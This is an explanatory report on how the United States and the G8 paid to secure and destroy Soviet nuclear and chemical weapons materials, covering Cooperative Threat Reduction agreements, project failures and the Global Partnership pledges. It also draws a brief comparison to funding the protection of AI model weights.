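# Paying for other states' security: Cooperative Threat Reduction, the G8 Global Partnership, the IAEA Nuclear Security Fund, and financing the protection of AI model weights

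## Why some states pay to secure dangerous materials in others

Since 1991 the United States, later joined by other wealthy countries, has paid to guard, count, remove and destroy nuclear weapons and materials in other states. People in the field call this work threat reduction, or nuclear security assistance. Most of the early money went to Russia and other former Soviet states, and later funding extended to other regions and to chemical and biological dangers. The donors were buying protection for themselves, because a thief who takes uranium from a badly locked laboratory in one country can use or sell it in any other. The arrangement still resembles foreign aid in that rich governments pay and poorer ones receive. Similar payments might one day protect the files that hold advanced AI systems.

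### The Soviet stockpile in 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it had about 27,000 active nuclear warheads. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 1995), some 15,000 of these were tactical weapons, the shorter-range kind that includes artillery shells, and the Soviet military had apparently kept them in all 15 republics. Only four republics had long-range strategic warheads, but Ukraine and Kazakhstan had so many that, if they had kept them, they would have become the world's third- and fourth-largest nuclear powers, each with more warheads than China, France and Britain combined.

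Soviet warheads were fairly well protected. Norris, writing *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* in January 1992, saw little danger that a dozen nuclear-armed states would soon replace one. The military had already pulled its tactical weapons back to Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, special troops guarded the bunkers, and by Soviet accounts every strategic weapon had an electronic lock that opened only with a code from higher command. Norris also described the industry behind the weapons, which was harder to secure. The CIA reportedly estimated that 900,000 people had clearance to work with nuclear weapons in some capacity, and that about 2,000 of them knew weapon design in detail.

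American officials worried more about material outside the warheads. The General Accounting Office (GAO), now called the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress and went to look at this material in March 1995. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) put Soviet production at up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 200 tonnes of plutonium. Much of this was outside weapons, at 80 to 100 research, naval and weapons-related sites, and an Energy Department official thought there might be 35 more.

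The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material by watching people. The state put its weapons plants in closed, secret cities, the KGB kept the staff under surveillance, and three people, one of them from the security services, generally had to be present when anyone handled material. Russian officials told GAO that this had worked as long as the borders were closed and punishments were severe. The bookkeeping was much weaker. Plants kept accounts on paper, mainly to show that they had met production quotas, and they estimated losses in pipes and machinery instead of measuring them. American laboratory officials suspected that some managers had kept material off the books to cover future shortfalls.

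After Soviet secrecy and discipline broke down, paper records were most of what remained to safeguard nuclear material. An official at one large weapons facility told GAO that workers there had gone months without pay, that outsiders now visited the closed city without background checks, and that thieves had taken platinum and gold, though no nuclear material. At the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering in Obninsk, staff were still counting their 70,000 to 80,000 small fuel disks of uranium and plutonium and could not give the auditors an exact number. In Kazakhstan, officials discovered about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for more than two dozen bombs, left over from a naval reactor programme that the Soviet navy had dropped years earlier.

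In 1996, GAO found no direct evidence of a black market, but police in Russia and Europe had seized stolen material in amounts from grams to kilograms. Nobody knew how much, if anything, the police had missed, because staff at a plant without a full inventory cannot tell when something is gone. The case for paying rested on those seizures and on the poor condition of the buildings and inventory records.

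### How little makes a bomb

Weapon-usable material is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, from which a nuclear explosive can be made. Uranium counts as highly enriched when more than 20 percent of it is the isotope uranium-235. Plutonium counts as separated when someone has extracted it chemically from used reactor fuel; until then the fuel is too radioactive to handle safely. Ordinary power stations are therefore a smaller worry, because most of them burn uranium of low enrichment and keep their plutonium locked up in spent fuel. (GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a later audit with the same main title, adds the rarer uranium-233 to the list.)

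GAO puts the amount needed for a bomb at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. These figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the U.S. Department of Energy has suggested that a bomb might need less. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium metal fill only about 1.3 litres. An inventory of 1,200 tonnes that was accurate to a tenth of one percent would still leave 1.2 tonnes in doubt, enough for 48 bombs at 25 kilograms each. GAO (2001) estimated that Russia alone had inherited 603 tonnes of uranium and plutonium in forms highly attractive to thieves, enough for almost 40,000 weapons.

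### Why the owner spends too little

A poor country may fail to guard its material because it has no money. But a country with money would also spend less than its neighbours would like, because it bears only part of the harm if a theft succeeds. Economists treat this as a problem of public goods, which people can use without using them up and which nobody can be stopped from using. Barrett (2006) explains in *Critical Factors for Providing Transnational Public Goods* that each country has a reason to let others pay for such goods, and that no world government exists to tax them all. Barrett's examples include peacekeeping and vaccines, but the reasoning also applies reasonably well to securing plutonium.

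Suppose a theft from one store of dangerous material would do $1 billion of harm, $100 million to the owner and $900 million to other countries. The owner can buy four security measures, each of which lowers the chance of a theft by some number of percentage points. A measure is worth the reduction in that chance multiplied by the harm.

| Measure (invented figures, in millions of dollars) | Cost | Fall in chance of theft | Worth to the owner | Worth to all countries |
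|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence and locks | 2 | 4 points | 4 | 40 |
| Radiation monitors at the gates | 5 | 2 points | 2 | 20 |
| Computerised inventory | 8 | 1 point | 1 | 10 |
| Second guard force | 6 | 0.1 point | 0.1 | 1 |

The state that owns the material buys only the fence, for 2 million. All countries together would benefit enough to justify the monitors and the inventory as well, for a total of 15 million. The second guard force is not worth its cost even then. The 13 million shortfall is not caused by poverty, though it grows if the owner cannot afford even the fence.

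Who pays the rest depends on how the harm abroad is spread. Suppose 600 million of it falls on one large, rich country and 300 million on many small ones. The large country gains 12 million from the monitors, which cost 5 million, so it will buy them alone. It gains only 6 million from the inventory, which costs 8 million, so it will not buy that alone. The small countries together gain 3 million from the inventory, which makes a joint purchase worthwhile, but each would rather wait for the others. Barrett notes that, in general, inequality among countries makes public goods easier to supply. A donor with a great deal to lose can start alone, but it needs partners for measures that cost more or reduce the risk less.

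Spending more on security at home is a poor substitute for securing materials abroad. Thieves go where security is weakest, so another fence around an American laboratory does very little to prevent theft from a store in Kazakhstan. A donor that wants the weakest site improved has to pay for work in another country.

With the same numbers, the owner can exploit the donor. The large country gains 24 million from the fence, so it would pay for that as well if it believed the owner would not. An owner who sees this has a reason to claim it cannot afford the fence. Donor money can also free the owner's own money for other uses, including new weapons. Congress tried to address both problems in the 1991 law that began the American programme. The law required the President to certify that each recipient was committed to investing substantially from its own resources and to forgoing any military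 modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs.

### Who has paid whom

On 27 November 1991, while the Soviet Union still existed, the U.S. Congress agreed to the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*, usually known as the Nunn–Lugar Act after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Congress named three dangers in the Act. The weapons could be divided unsafely among the successor states, someone could seize, steal, sell or use them, and weapons or the knowledge of how to build them could leave Soviet territory. Congress declared that helping was in the security interest of the United States and let the President move up to 400 million dollars out of the defence budget. It also told the President to encourage repayment in oil, minerals or industrial goods. The Act led to the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme, through which the Department of Defense paid for work in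 Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

The US Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, began working directly with Russian nuclear institutes in April 1994. In 1995 it set up a programme of material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A), which covers the fences and guards that keep thieves out, the seals and access rules that control who handles the material, and the inventories that reveal a loss. GAO reported in 2020 that the department had spent more than a billion dollars on such projects in Russia over two decades. Russia ended nearly all of the cooperation in December 2014 in response to American sanctions over Ukraine.

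In 2002, other donors joined in two ways. The G8, a group of large industrial countries that then included Russia, agreed on the Global Partnership, pledging up to 20 billion dollars over ten years, according to the Norwegian environmental organisation Bellona. Its members funded projects agreed with the recipient, at first mainly Russia. The same year, the IAEA opened its Nuclear Security Fund. States pay into it voluntarily, and the agency uses the money to help other member states, for example with training and advisory visits.

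These programmes have all outlived the emergency that produced them, though with less money and attention than they once had. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, reports that the Nuclear Security Fund still pays for most of the IAEA's security work but has fewer donors, that the Global Partnership has turned towards chemical and biological threats, and that American budgets for nuclear security abroad are in a "nosedive". Hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium remain in 22 countries, each of which has sovereign responsibility for guarding its own (Foreign Service Journal, 2026).

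### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, when its developer runs enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. By contrast, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated that running a leading model costs under half a cent in computing per 750 words or so. Someone who copies the weights can therefore run the model if they have some computing power and know its basic structure, which they might work out from the weights. RAND excludes models that developers have published for anyone to download, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

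An AI developer, like the owner of a uranium store, would bear only part of the harm from a theft, which raises the question of who should pay to prevent it. The developer would lose its commercial lead, but other people would face whatever the thief did with the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could strip out the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. RAND also separates the two interests, noting that companies have always had a commercial motive to protect their models and that the security of the wider public is an additional one. There is little evidence of actual theft, as was true of nuclear material in 1996. RAND knew of one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irretrievably, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Weak defences are a clearer worry. On 5 December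 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) covered a new report which found that even these two companies lack sufficient protection against state-backed hackers. They are among the richest developers in the world, and a smaller company or a public laboratory in a poorer country would have far less to spend on reaching the higher levels of RAND's five-level security scale.

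The nuclear programmes offer three decades of experience in paying for other states' security, covering legal agreements, fundraising, equipment, the removal of material, training and politics. Some of that experience may depend on the physical properties of uranium. A stolen kilogram will show up as missing in a good inventory, whereas a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The file will also often belong to a private company with which no foreign government has ever signed a security agreement. A donor would need to work out which parts of the nuclear record it could reuse to protect model weights, and which worked only because the guarded material was a heavy metal in a state-owned building.

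## How Cooperative Threat Reduction turned American money into work abroad

By 2005 Congress had authorised more than $5 billion for the Defense Department's CTR programme, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005). Recipient governments mostly got goods and services instead of cash. The Pentagon bought machinery, and later whole projects, largely from American firms, leaving the recipient with a scrapped missile or a finished building. Both governments had to sign several layers of agreement before work could start. The programme's two most expensive failures came from matters those agreements didn't cover.

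### From Congress to the contractor

The programme's money came from the annual defence budget, in which Congress often capped spending on each kind of project. The President then had to certify that the recipient was committed to the Nunn–Lugar Act's six conditions, including letting Americans verify the destruction of weapons. Officials also had to give Congress 15 days' notice before committing the money.

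The next step was an umbrella agreement, a treaty-level contract that legally protects a donor's staff, money and equipment in the recipient state. The United States and Russia signed theirs, the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (SSD stood for "safe, secure dismantlement"), on 17 June 1992. It has 14 short articles.

The liability article settled in advance who would pay for accidents. Russia promised not to sue the United States, its contractors or the employees of either if, for example, a contractor's crane dropped a missile on a Russian crew. If the accident also hurt people in a nearby village, Russia had to handle their claims. The article made no express exception for harm that an American caused on purpose, which mattered later.

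The immunity article gave American officials working in Russia the legal status of an embassy's administrative and technical staff, which shielded them from prosecution. The tax articles exempted the work from Russian taxes and let equipment enter without duties or licences. Without such an exemption, part of the money would go to the recipient's treasury. The US Energy Department had this problem in its programme for guarding nuclear material, which paid Russian institutes directly. GAO found in 2000 that Russia was taxing the institutes and their subcontractors, and that the department did not know how much of its money had gone to taxes.

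Russia also promised not to pass the aid to anyone else, or use it for another purpose, without written American consent. To check this, Americans could examine how Russia used the equipment, services and training they had supplied, "if possible" at the site, and could inspect the records until three years after the agreement ended. They had no right to inspect the Russian weapons or fuel that the equipment was meant to handle.

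Under an umbrella agreement, the Defense Department still had to sign an implementing agreement for each kind of work with a ministry or agency in the recipient state. This set the type and amount of aid, and the two sides usually amended it every year to add money. If an implementing agreement or amendment went unsigned, the money stopped. GAO reported that Russia took more than 18 months to sign an agreement on transporting warheads securely, because it did not want to reveal the locations of storage sites it planned to close. In 2004 Kazakhstan took more than six months over one annual amendment, which delayed security work at its biological institutes. Russia had still not signed any implementing agreement for biological work by 2005, so the Pentagon ran those projects through an international science centre in Moscow and limited the kinds of projects it would start.

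The Pentagon could sign contracts only after that. In 1992 it mainly bought cranes, cutting tools and vehicles and handed them over. Later it hired firms to do the dismantling, and from 2001 five large American contractors ran most of the projects with teams of subcontractors. Some of the money went to Russian firms, including the shipyards that cut up submarines. Susan Koch's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Negotiations* lists the jobs among the reasons Russian officials wanted the programme to continue.

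Customs could still delay deliveries. In early 2004 the Russian government reorganised itself, including the committee that granted CTR's tax exemptions and resolved customs problems. Work on a chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye had to wait until the equipment cleared customs.

### What the money bought

The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) gives the official totals as of 31 January 2014, when CTR had helped to deactivate 7,616 nuclear warheads and take out of service 2,531 missiles, 1,187 launchers and silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. In 1991 the Soviet strategic force had more than 11,000 warheads on about 2,340 missiles and 162 bombers. The programme physically destroyed missiles, silos and submarines, but deactivated warheads are only no longer deployed and may still be in storage.

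The biggest political result was that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory, which the Congressional Research Service credits to promises of American money and technical help. By the end of 1996 the warheads were back in Russia. Congress appropriated $594 million for destroying missiles, bombers and silos in Ukraine, $64.6 million in Kazakhstan and only $3.3 million in Belarus. The work continued long after the warheads left. Ukraine and the United States disagreed for years about how to get rid of the solid fuel in Ukraine's SS-24 missiles, and the Pentagon was still asking for $1.3 million for Ukraine in its 2016 budget.

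The United States paid for much of a plant at Shchuch'ye, in Russia, to destroy chemical weapons. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006) reported that more than $1 billion had been authorised for the plant since 1992, and that it was meant to destroy about 14 percent of Russia's stockpile. Russia opened the plant in 2009 and announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons.

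These are the largest items for which the two agencies give totals. Some are appropriations and others are authorisations, and they cover different years, so the sum of about $5.2 billion is only a rough guide.

| Work | Fiscal years | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles, silos, bombers and submarines | 1993–2015 | 2,436 |
| Building the Shchuch'ye plant | 1992–2006 | more than 1,000 |
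| Securing warhead storage sites | 1995–2011 | about 840 |
| Storing uranium and plutonium from warheads | 1992–2001 | 484 |
| Making warhead transport safer | 1992–2011 | 409 |

The spending in the first line comes to less than $1 million per missile. It also covered the silos, bombers and submarines, though Russia did part of the work itself.

The counts come from the agency that ran the programme, but they are fairly believable because missiles and submarines are large and the arms control treaties had rules for eliminating them. It is harder to say how many of these weapons Russia would have scrapped anyway. Koch argues that Russia could afford neither to keep its huge stockpiles nor to reduce them. In 1992 the two presidents agreed that the planned cuts could finish some years early if the United States helped to pay, so at least part of the money's effect was to speed up the cuts. The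 Pentagon did little to find out more. It had completed 77 projects by June 2005, and GAO found that it had not done a final review of any of them.

### The fuel plant at Krasnoyarsk

Soviet liquid-fuelled missiles burned a toxic propellant called heptyl. Russia could not scrap the missiles without finding somewhere to put the heptyl, and in the early 1990s it asked for help disposing of 30,000 tonnes of it and 123,000 tonnes of the oxidiser that makes it burn. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) describes what followed.

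The Pentagon first offered mobile incinerators to destroy the rocket fuel heptyl. In 1994 it decided to hold a competition for a better method, and in April 1995 it gave the American company Thiokol a contract to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that would turn the fuel into commercial products. Russia expected the plant to start work by the end of 1997. It was nearly complete in April 2002, but by then there was almost no heptyl left for it to process.

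Heptyl also fuels the Proton, a rocket that launches satellites, and Russia had begun selling launches to foreign customers. In 1996, as launches picked up, Russian officials decided to reprocess missile heptyl for the Proton. Between 1995 and June 2002 Russia launched 102 heptyl-fuelled rockets, which burned about 12,500 tonnes, and engine tests may have used a great deal more. American officials first heard of this informally in January 2002. On 13 February an official of the Russian Aviation and Space Agency confirmed by telephone that the storage tanks were almost empty.

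By then the United States had spent $95.5 million on two plants, about $85.4 million of it on the heptyl plant and $10.1 million on designing an oxidiser plant, which the Pentagon cancelled that July. It had also spent at least $41.7 million on railcars, tank containers and transport, some of which had carried fuel away from missile sites. Guarding and maintaining the idle heptyl plant cost more than $197,000 a month. In September 2002 officials estimated that its valuable parts would sell for about $3 million, and the following February the Pentagon approved dismantling it.

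**The agreements did not oblige Russia to deliver the fuel.** The implementing agreement listed what the Pentagon might provide, and under it Russia had only to supply documents with recommended specifications for the aid. The letters and joint statement that later replaced the incinerators with a plant did not add a duty to deliver. None of the documents gave Americans access to the storage tanks or set out what would follow if Russia did not use the plant.

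A better audit might have caught the problem years earlier. Under the implementing agreement, inspectors had to give 30 days' written notice and could make at most three inspections a year, at no more than two sites at a time. They checked the serial numbers on the American tank containers against a list and noted the containers' condition. They had neither the equipment nor the training to check what was inside, so they relied on what the accompanying Russian officials told them. They had no right to see the rail records that would have shown where the containers went. Inspections under this agreement stopped after June 1999 because the two governments had agreed to negotiate new procedures and the Pentagon did not arrange talks until July 2002.

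Russian officials had also warned the Pentagon in December 1992 that they planned to use some of the heptyl, about 3,000 tonnes by their estimate, for space launches. Pentagon officials later told GAO, however, that Russians had said the fuel could not be used in the commercial space programme. Whichever account is right, the project's risk plans never mentioned that Russia might want the fuel back.

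Russia may not have set out to deceive anyone. The Pentagon had made its 1993 agreement with a Russian defence industry committee, whose role passed to the Ministry of Economics in 1998 and to the space agency only in 2000. None of them controlled the heptyl, which belonged to the Ministry of Defence. That ministry was selling it to the company that built the Proton. The space agency's project manager said that he learned of the sales only in December 2001, while the Ministry of Defence kept asking him when the plant would be ready. He gave the ministry 75 percent of the blame and his own agency 25 percent, and said that the Pentagon should have had an agreement with the ministry. The auditors did not contact the ministry, so its view is missing. If he was right, even a strict delivery clause might have failed unless it also bound the Ministry of Defence.

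The loss was mostly financial. The United States wanted the fuel gone so that Russia could scrap the missiles, and burning it in Proton rockets got rid of it. But the $95.5 million could have gone to other dismantling work.

### Votkinsk and Mayak

The next failure began in April 1997, when the Pentagon hired Lockheed Martin, for $52.4 million, to design and build a plant for burning 17,494 tonnes of solid rocket fuel in a closed chamber. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported in 2003 that people in Perm, the first site, had raised environmental objections, so the planners moved the plant to Votkinsk in February 1998. Residents there protested too. American managers continued the design, expecting the regional government to issue the permits, and Russian officials said in July 2002 that the land would be available by September. In January 2003 the officials wrote that the region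 had refused to provide the land. The Pentagon had spent $99.7 million by that April, and the plant was never built.

The implementing agreement did not make Russia responsible for getting the land. The contract made things worse because it covered the whole job from design to construction, with no natural stopping point. The Pentagon later agreed to reimburse Russia for burning solid fuel only after the fuel had burned, so that Russia carried the risk of delay.

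After these two failures, the Pentagon began to write down what each side had to do. From 2003, joint plans listed commitments such as a Russian schedule for delivering missiles to the plant, and either side could halt the work if the other did not do its part. Managers also split projects into phases and had to show that a project was on track before committing money to the next phase. In 2004 the Pentagon used its new power to halt work at Shchuch'ye, stopping new construction from March to June, until Russia dropped its demand for unnecessary changes to a boiler house. The Inspector General had also wanted agreements to include remedies for broken promises, but the Pentagon's policy office doubted that this would help. A donor's strongest remedy is to stop paying, and paying in phases keeps that option open. In the heptyl case, the Americans had little left to withhold because they had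 spent nearly all the money before they learned of the problem.

The access problem was harder to solve. The United States spent about $335 million on a storage facility at Mayak, a nuclear complex near the city of Ozersk, for uranium and plutonium from dismantled Russian warheads. The facility was finished in December 2003. GAO had warned in 1994 that no agreement let Americans check what went into it, and there was still none in June 2005. Russia began storing material there in July 2006. The building is secure and in use, but as of 2005 the Americans had no reasonable assurance that Russia would store only material from dismantled weapons there or that it would not reuse the material.

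### The fight over liability

The umbrella agreement ran for seven years, the time the two governments expected the Mayak store to take. In 1999 the Americans thought they could renew it by exchanging notes, but Russia asked for changes to the articles on tax, liability, audits and immunity. Koch, who was a US government official, explains that Russia had almost no laws of its own on these matters in 1992 but had many by 1999, some of which conflicted with the agreement. Russian officials probably also saw the agreement as a relic of a time when their government was too inexperienced to bargain well.

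American negotiators thought that Congress would cut the budget if they accepted weaker terms. The Pentagon's contracts required 30 days' notice, so in mid-May 1999 it told its contractors that all work in Russia would close down on 17 June unless the two governments had signed an extension. The negotiators assured the Russians that this was not a threat, but it put pressure on the Russian ministries that benefited from the programme. Koch thinks the agreement's breadth helped, because letting it lapse would have stopped missile, warhead and chemical weapons work at the same time, so several ministries had something to lose. In late May Russia proposed to apply the extension provisionally while its parliament considered ratifying it. The two sides signed in mid-June, with small changes such as giving immunity only to American officials and not to contractors.

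Russia still refused to copy the liability article into other agreements. It also refused to bring new projects under the umbrella agreement unless the Pentagon's CTR programme ran and funded them.

In 2012 the United States offered to extend the agreement again on mostly the same terms. Russia could now afford much of the work itself, and its officials did not want American contractors in sensitive military sites. They also complained that Americans could inspect Russian facilities without giving Russians similar access in the United States. That October they said they would let the agreement lapse, and it expired on 17 June 2013.

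Three days earlier the two governments had signed a replacement, a protocol to a multilateral agreement that European donors had used since 2003 to pay for nuclear clean-up in Russia. Inside Defense reported that, under the compromise on liability, Russia would not prosecute Americans for accidents unless it believed they had meant to cause injury, death or damage, in which case officials from both countries would consult. Russia's 1998 agreement with the United States on disposing of plutonium had already denied protection for deliberate acts, so on this point the Americans had moved towards the Russian position.

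Much of the cooperation between the United States and Russia ended in June 2013, although the White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) described the protocol as reinforcing a "longstanding partnership". Russia's Ministry of Defence did not join the new arrangement, so joint work on destroying missiles and on moving and guarding warheads stopped, as did the existing chemical weapons projects. Most of the missile and warhead work was nearly finished anyway. The Energy Department continued to help civilian nuclear sites until Russia ended nearly all cooperation in December 2014.

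### CTR without Russia

In a law for fiscal year 2004, Congress first let the Pentagon spend CTR money outside the former Soviet Union. The first recipient was Albania, which wanted to destroy a stock of chemical weapons. By 2013 the Pentagon was spending roughly as much of this money outside the region as inside it. The programme later helped destroy Syria's chemical weapons, which had to be moved out of the country first, and paid for a border surveillance network in Jordan.

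Biological work has since become the largest part of the program, making up nearly 60 percent of the 2016 budget request. The Congressional Research Service describes it as improving practice in laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens and building systems to detect disease outbreaks, particularly in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Its results are harder to measure than those of the missile work, because a donor can see that a submarine is gone but cannot easily tell how much a course for laboratory staff has reduced a threat.

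Once the Russian work ended, the budget fell from $581 million in fiscal year 2014 to $365 million in 2015, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year 2016 Budget Estimates* (2015). It was still about $360 million in 2021, after Congress added about $120 million to the administration's request, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts*. For fiscal year 2026 it is $282.8 million, less than half the 2014 figure even before adjusting for inflation. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, describes the work as helping civilian and military departments in partner countries to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction. In its *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026), the department asks Congress for $221.3 million for 2027, a cut of 22 percent, in a budget meant to make allies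 and partners carry more of the burden of their own defence.

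## The G8 Global Partnership and its 20 billion dollar pledge

For ten years the United States paid for CTR out of its own defence budget. In June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaders of the G8 (the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Russia) met at Kananaskis in Canada and launched the Global Partnership. They pledged to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, half from the United States and half from the other members, for work that would begin in Russia. Officials called the formula "10 plus 10 over 10". By 2012 the members had reportedly spent about $22 billion, but it is much less certain how much of that was new money, or how much kept weapons away from terrorists.

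### The Kananaskis terms

The G8 (2002) agreed on six principles and nine guidelines for projects. Under the principles, every country that joins should support the treaties against weapons of mass destruction, account for dangerous materials, protect the buildings that hold them, police its borders, control exports and reduce stocks. The G8 reasoned that smaller stocks give terrorists less to acquire. Four of the six principles include a promise to help states that lack the money or skills to comply.

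The guidelines set out how a donor and a recipient should run a project. Several repeat terms of the 1992 umbrella agreement between the United States and Russia, including tax exemption and protection from liability. The leaders also wanted donors to have adequate access to work sites and each project to have clear milestones, with the option of suspending or ending projects that missed them. Pentagon officials had just learned at Krasnoyarsk how important access and milestones were.

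The leaders meant the guidelines as a basis for negotiating agreements, which "should, as necessary" contain the listed terms, so each new donor still had to reach its own agreement with Russia on liability and access. Germany and Italy had signed agreements on submarines and chemical weapons by the G8's 2004 progress report. Some countries needed three or four years to set up their programmes in Russia, which left them six or seven years to spend a ten-year pledge.

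A government could also contribute without sending money, through a debt-for-programme exchange. It would cancel part of what Russia owed it, and Russia would spend an agreed sum of its own on work such as dismantling submarines.

### What each member pledged

A research project that tracked the Partnership added up the pledges in May 2005, and the U.S. House of Representatives published the result. The table below uses the project's figures and that month's exchange rates. The last column comes from the G8 (2010) progress report, issued at the summit in Muskoka, Canada.

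| Member | Ten-year pledge | Millions of dollars | Dollars a year per million dollars of GDP | Work in Russia it had helped to fund by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 billion | 10,000 | 96 | Shchuch'ye chemical weapons plant, submarines, guarding nuclear material |
| Russia | $2 billion | 2,000 | 148 | Chemical weapons plants, submarines |
| Germany | up to $1.5 billion | 1,500 | 69 | Gorny, Kambarka and Pochep chemical weapons plants, store for submarine reactors |
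| Italy | €1 billion | 1,300 | about 90 | Shchuch'ye, submarines, a ship to carry spent fuel |
| European Union | €1 billion | about 1,300 | – | Gorny, Kambarka, Shchuch'ye, submarines |
| France | €750 million | 971 | about 60 | Shchuch'ye, clean-up of the Gremikha naval base |
| Canada | C$1 billion | 800 | 87 | Shchuch'ye, Kizner chemical weapons plant, submarines |
| United Kingdom | $750 million | 750 | 49 | Shchuch'ye, submarines, waste and fuel at Andreeva Bay |
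| Japan | just over $200 million | 200 | 6 | Submarines |
| Nine smaller donors | – | about 235 | – | Mostly shares in the same projects |

The donors other than the United States and Russia had pledged about $7.1 billion, $2.9 billion short of their half of the $20 billion. If Russia's $2 billion counts towards that half, the gap shrinks to $0.9 billion. Excluding Russia's pledge, the United States had promised 58 percent of the total. Pledges were also uneven relative to income. Japan, the group's second-largest economy, promised $6 a year per million dollars of GDP, a sixteenth of the American rate. But even the American pledge came to less than 0.01 percent of GDP a year, so none of these governments was short of money for the purpose.

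How much each member actually spent is much less clear. The text of the 2010 progress report names the donors for each plant and shipyard but not the amounts they gave. An American official, writing that June in the Stanley Center's *The Future Role of the G-8 Global Partnership*, expected the United States to meet its $10 billion pledge by 2012. The figure of around $22 billion for all members comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Global Partnership on WMD*, written in 2013 by Alan Heyes, who had managed British projects in the former Soviet Union. Heyes took it from an interview with Thomas Countryman, an American assistant secretary of state, and did not break it down by country or explain whether it included Russia's own spending.

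If the United States spent exactly the $10 billion it had pledged, the other partners, including Russia, spent $12 billion, about $2.9 billion more than they had pledged by May 2005. The extra could have come from later pledges, a stronger euro, or Russia, which paid a good deal towards its own submarine and chemical weapons work. Alternatively, the United States may have spent more than it pledged.

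### Was the pledge kept?

A pledge is money promised, a commitment is money legally assigned to a project, and a disbursement is money paid out. Pledges can be loosely worded. Blair (2002), in *2002 Statement on the G8 Summit in Canada*, told Parliament that the United Kingdom "plans to commit up to $750 million" over the decade, which expressed only an intention to commit money and set a maximum but no minimum. The $20 billion was also an "up to" figure. In 2009, seven years into the ten-year period, the G8 conceded that members still had not turned all of their initial pledges into projects.

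At Kananaskis the leaders limited the pledge to new or expanded projects, but they counted all funds that governments disbursed or released after the announcement, even if they had planned the spending earlier. For example, Congress had been authorising money for the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye since 1992, yet in 2010 the G8 presented it as the best example of what the Partnership had made possible. The plant was arguably an expanded project, because other donors contributed to it, but the American money would probably have gone there anyway.

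Outside observers did not settle how much of the pledge was new money. *G8 Money Mobilized* (Kirton 2003) listed the whole $20 billion as "new money promised" in 2002, and the repeat of the promise a year later as old money. Kirton, who studied the summits at the University of Toronto, classified sums by the wording of the leaders' documents. This method can identify money that was announced twice, but not money that was already in a government's budget when it was first announced.

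The total depends on whether it counts Russia's spending on itself. If the reported $22 billion includes the $2 billion Russia had pledged for that purpose, the rest comes to roughly $20 billion.

The next step is to subtract American money that was already flowing. By 2005 Congress had authorised a little over $5 billion for CTR in 14 yearly budgets, or about $360 million a year. At that rate, CTR would have supplied about $3.6 billion over the ten years without any Partnership, which leaves $16.4 billion. The $3.6 billion probably understates the old money, because it excludes what the US Energy and State Departments were spending before 2002, and some other members also had their own programmes by then.

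The last adjustment is for inflation. With prices rising 2.5 percent a year, ten equal yearly payments are worth about 87.5 percent of their face value in first-year prices, which reduces $16.4 billion to $14.4 billion.

| What counts | Billions of dollars | Share of the $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All reported spending | 22.0 | 110% |
| Without Russia's spending on itself | 20.0 | 100% |
| Also without earlier CTR spending | 16.4 | 82% |
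| The same in 2002 prices | 14.4 | 72% |

Changes in exchange rates, by contrast, raised the total in dollars. Members had pledged about 2.9 billion euros, which was worth roughly $2.9 billion in the summer of 2002 and about $3.75 billion by May 2005. This added some $850 million to the total although no government had promised more money, and the increase would not necessarily have bought more work from a Russian shipyard that charged in roubles.

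The leaders met their pledge under the rule they set for themselves. The lower rows are a better guide to how much extra money the summit produced, though nobody knows what Congress would have done without the pledge. CTR's budget might have shrunk after 2002 if other countries had not been paying too, in which case some of the $3.6 billion should be counted as extra.

### Submarines, chemical weapons and terrorists

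The leaders named four priorities at Kananaskis: destroying chemical weapons, dismantling decommissioned nuclear submarines, disposing of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), and finding work for former weapons scientists. Most of the non-American money went to the first two.

By December 2009 Russia had destroyed 18,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, 45 percent of its stockpile. The plants at Gorny and Kambarka, which Germany, the European Union and several smaller donors had helped to build, had already finished their work. The plant at Shchuch'ye had 15 foreign donors. The submarine work was further along, with shipyards having dismantled 181 of the 198 decommissioned boats in the northwest and the Far East. Three years later Heyes reported that this work was complete, but gave the total as 192 boats.

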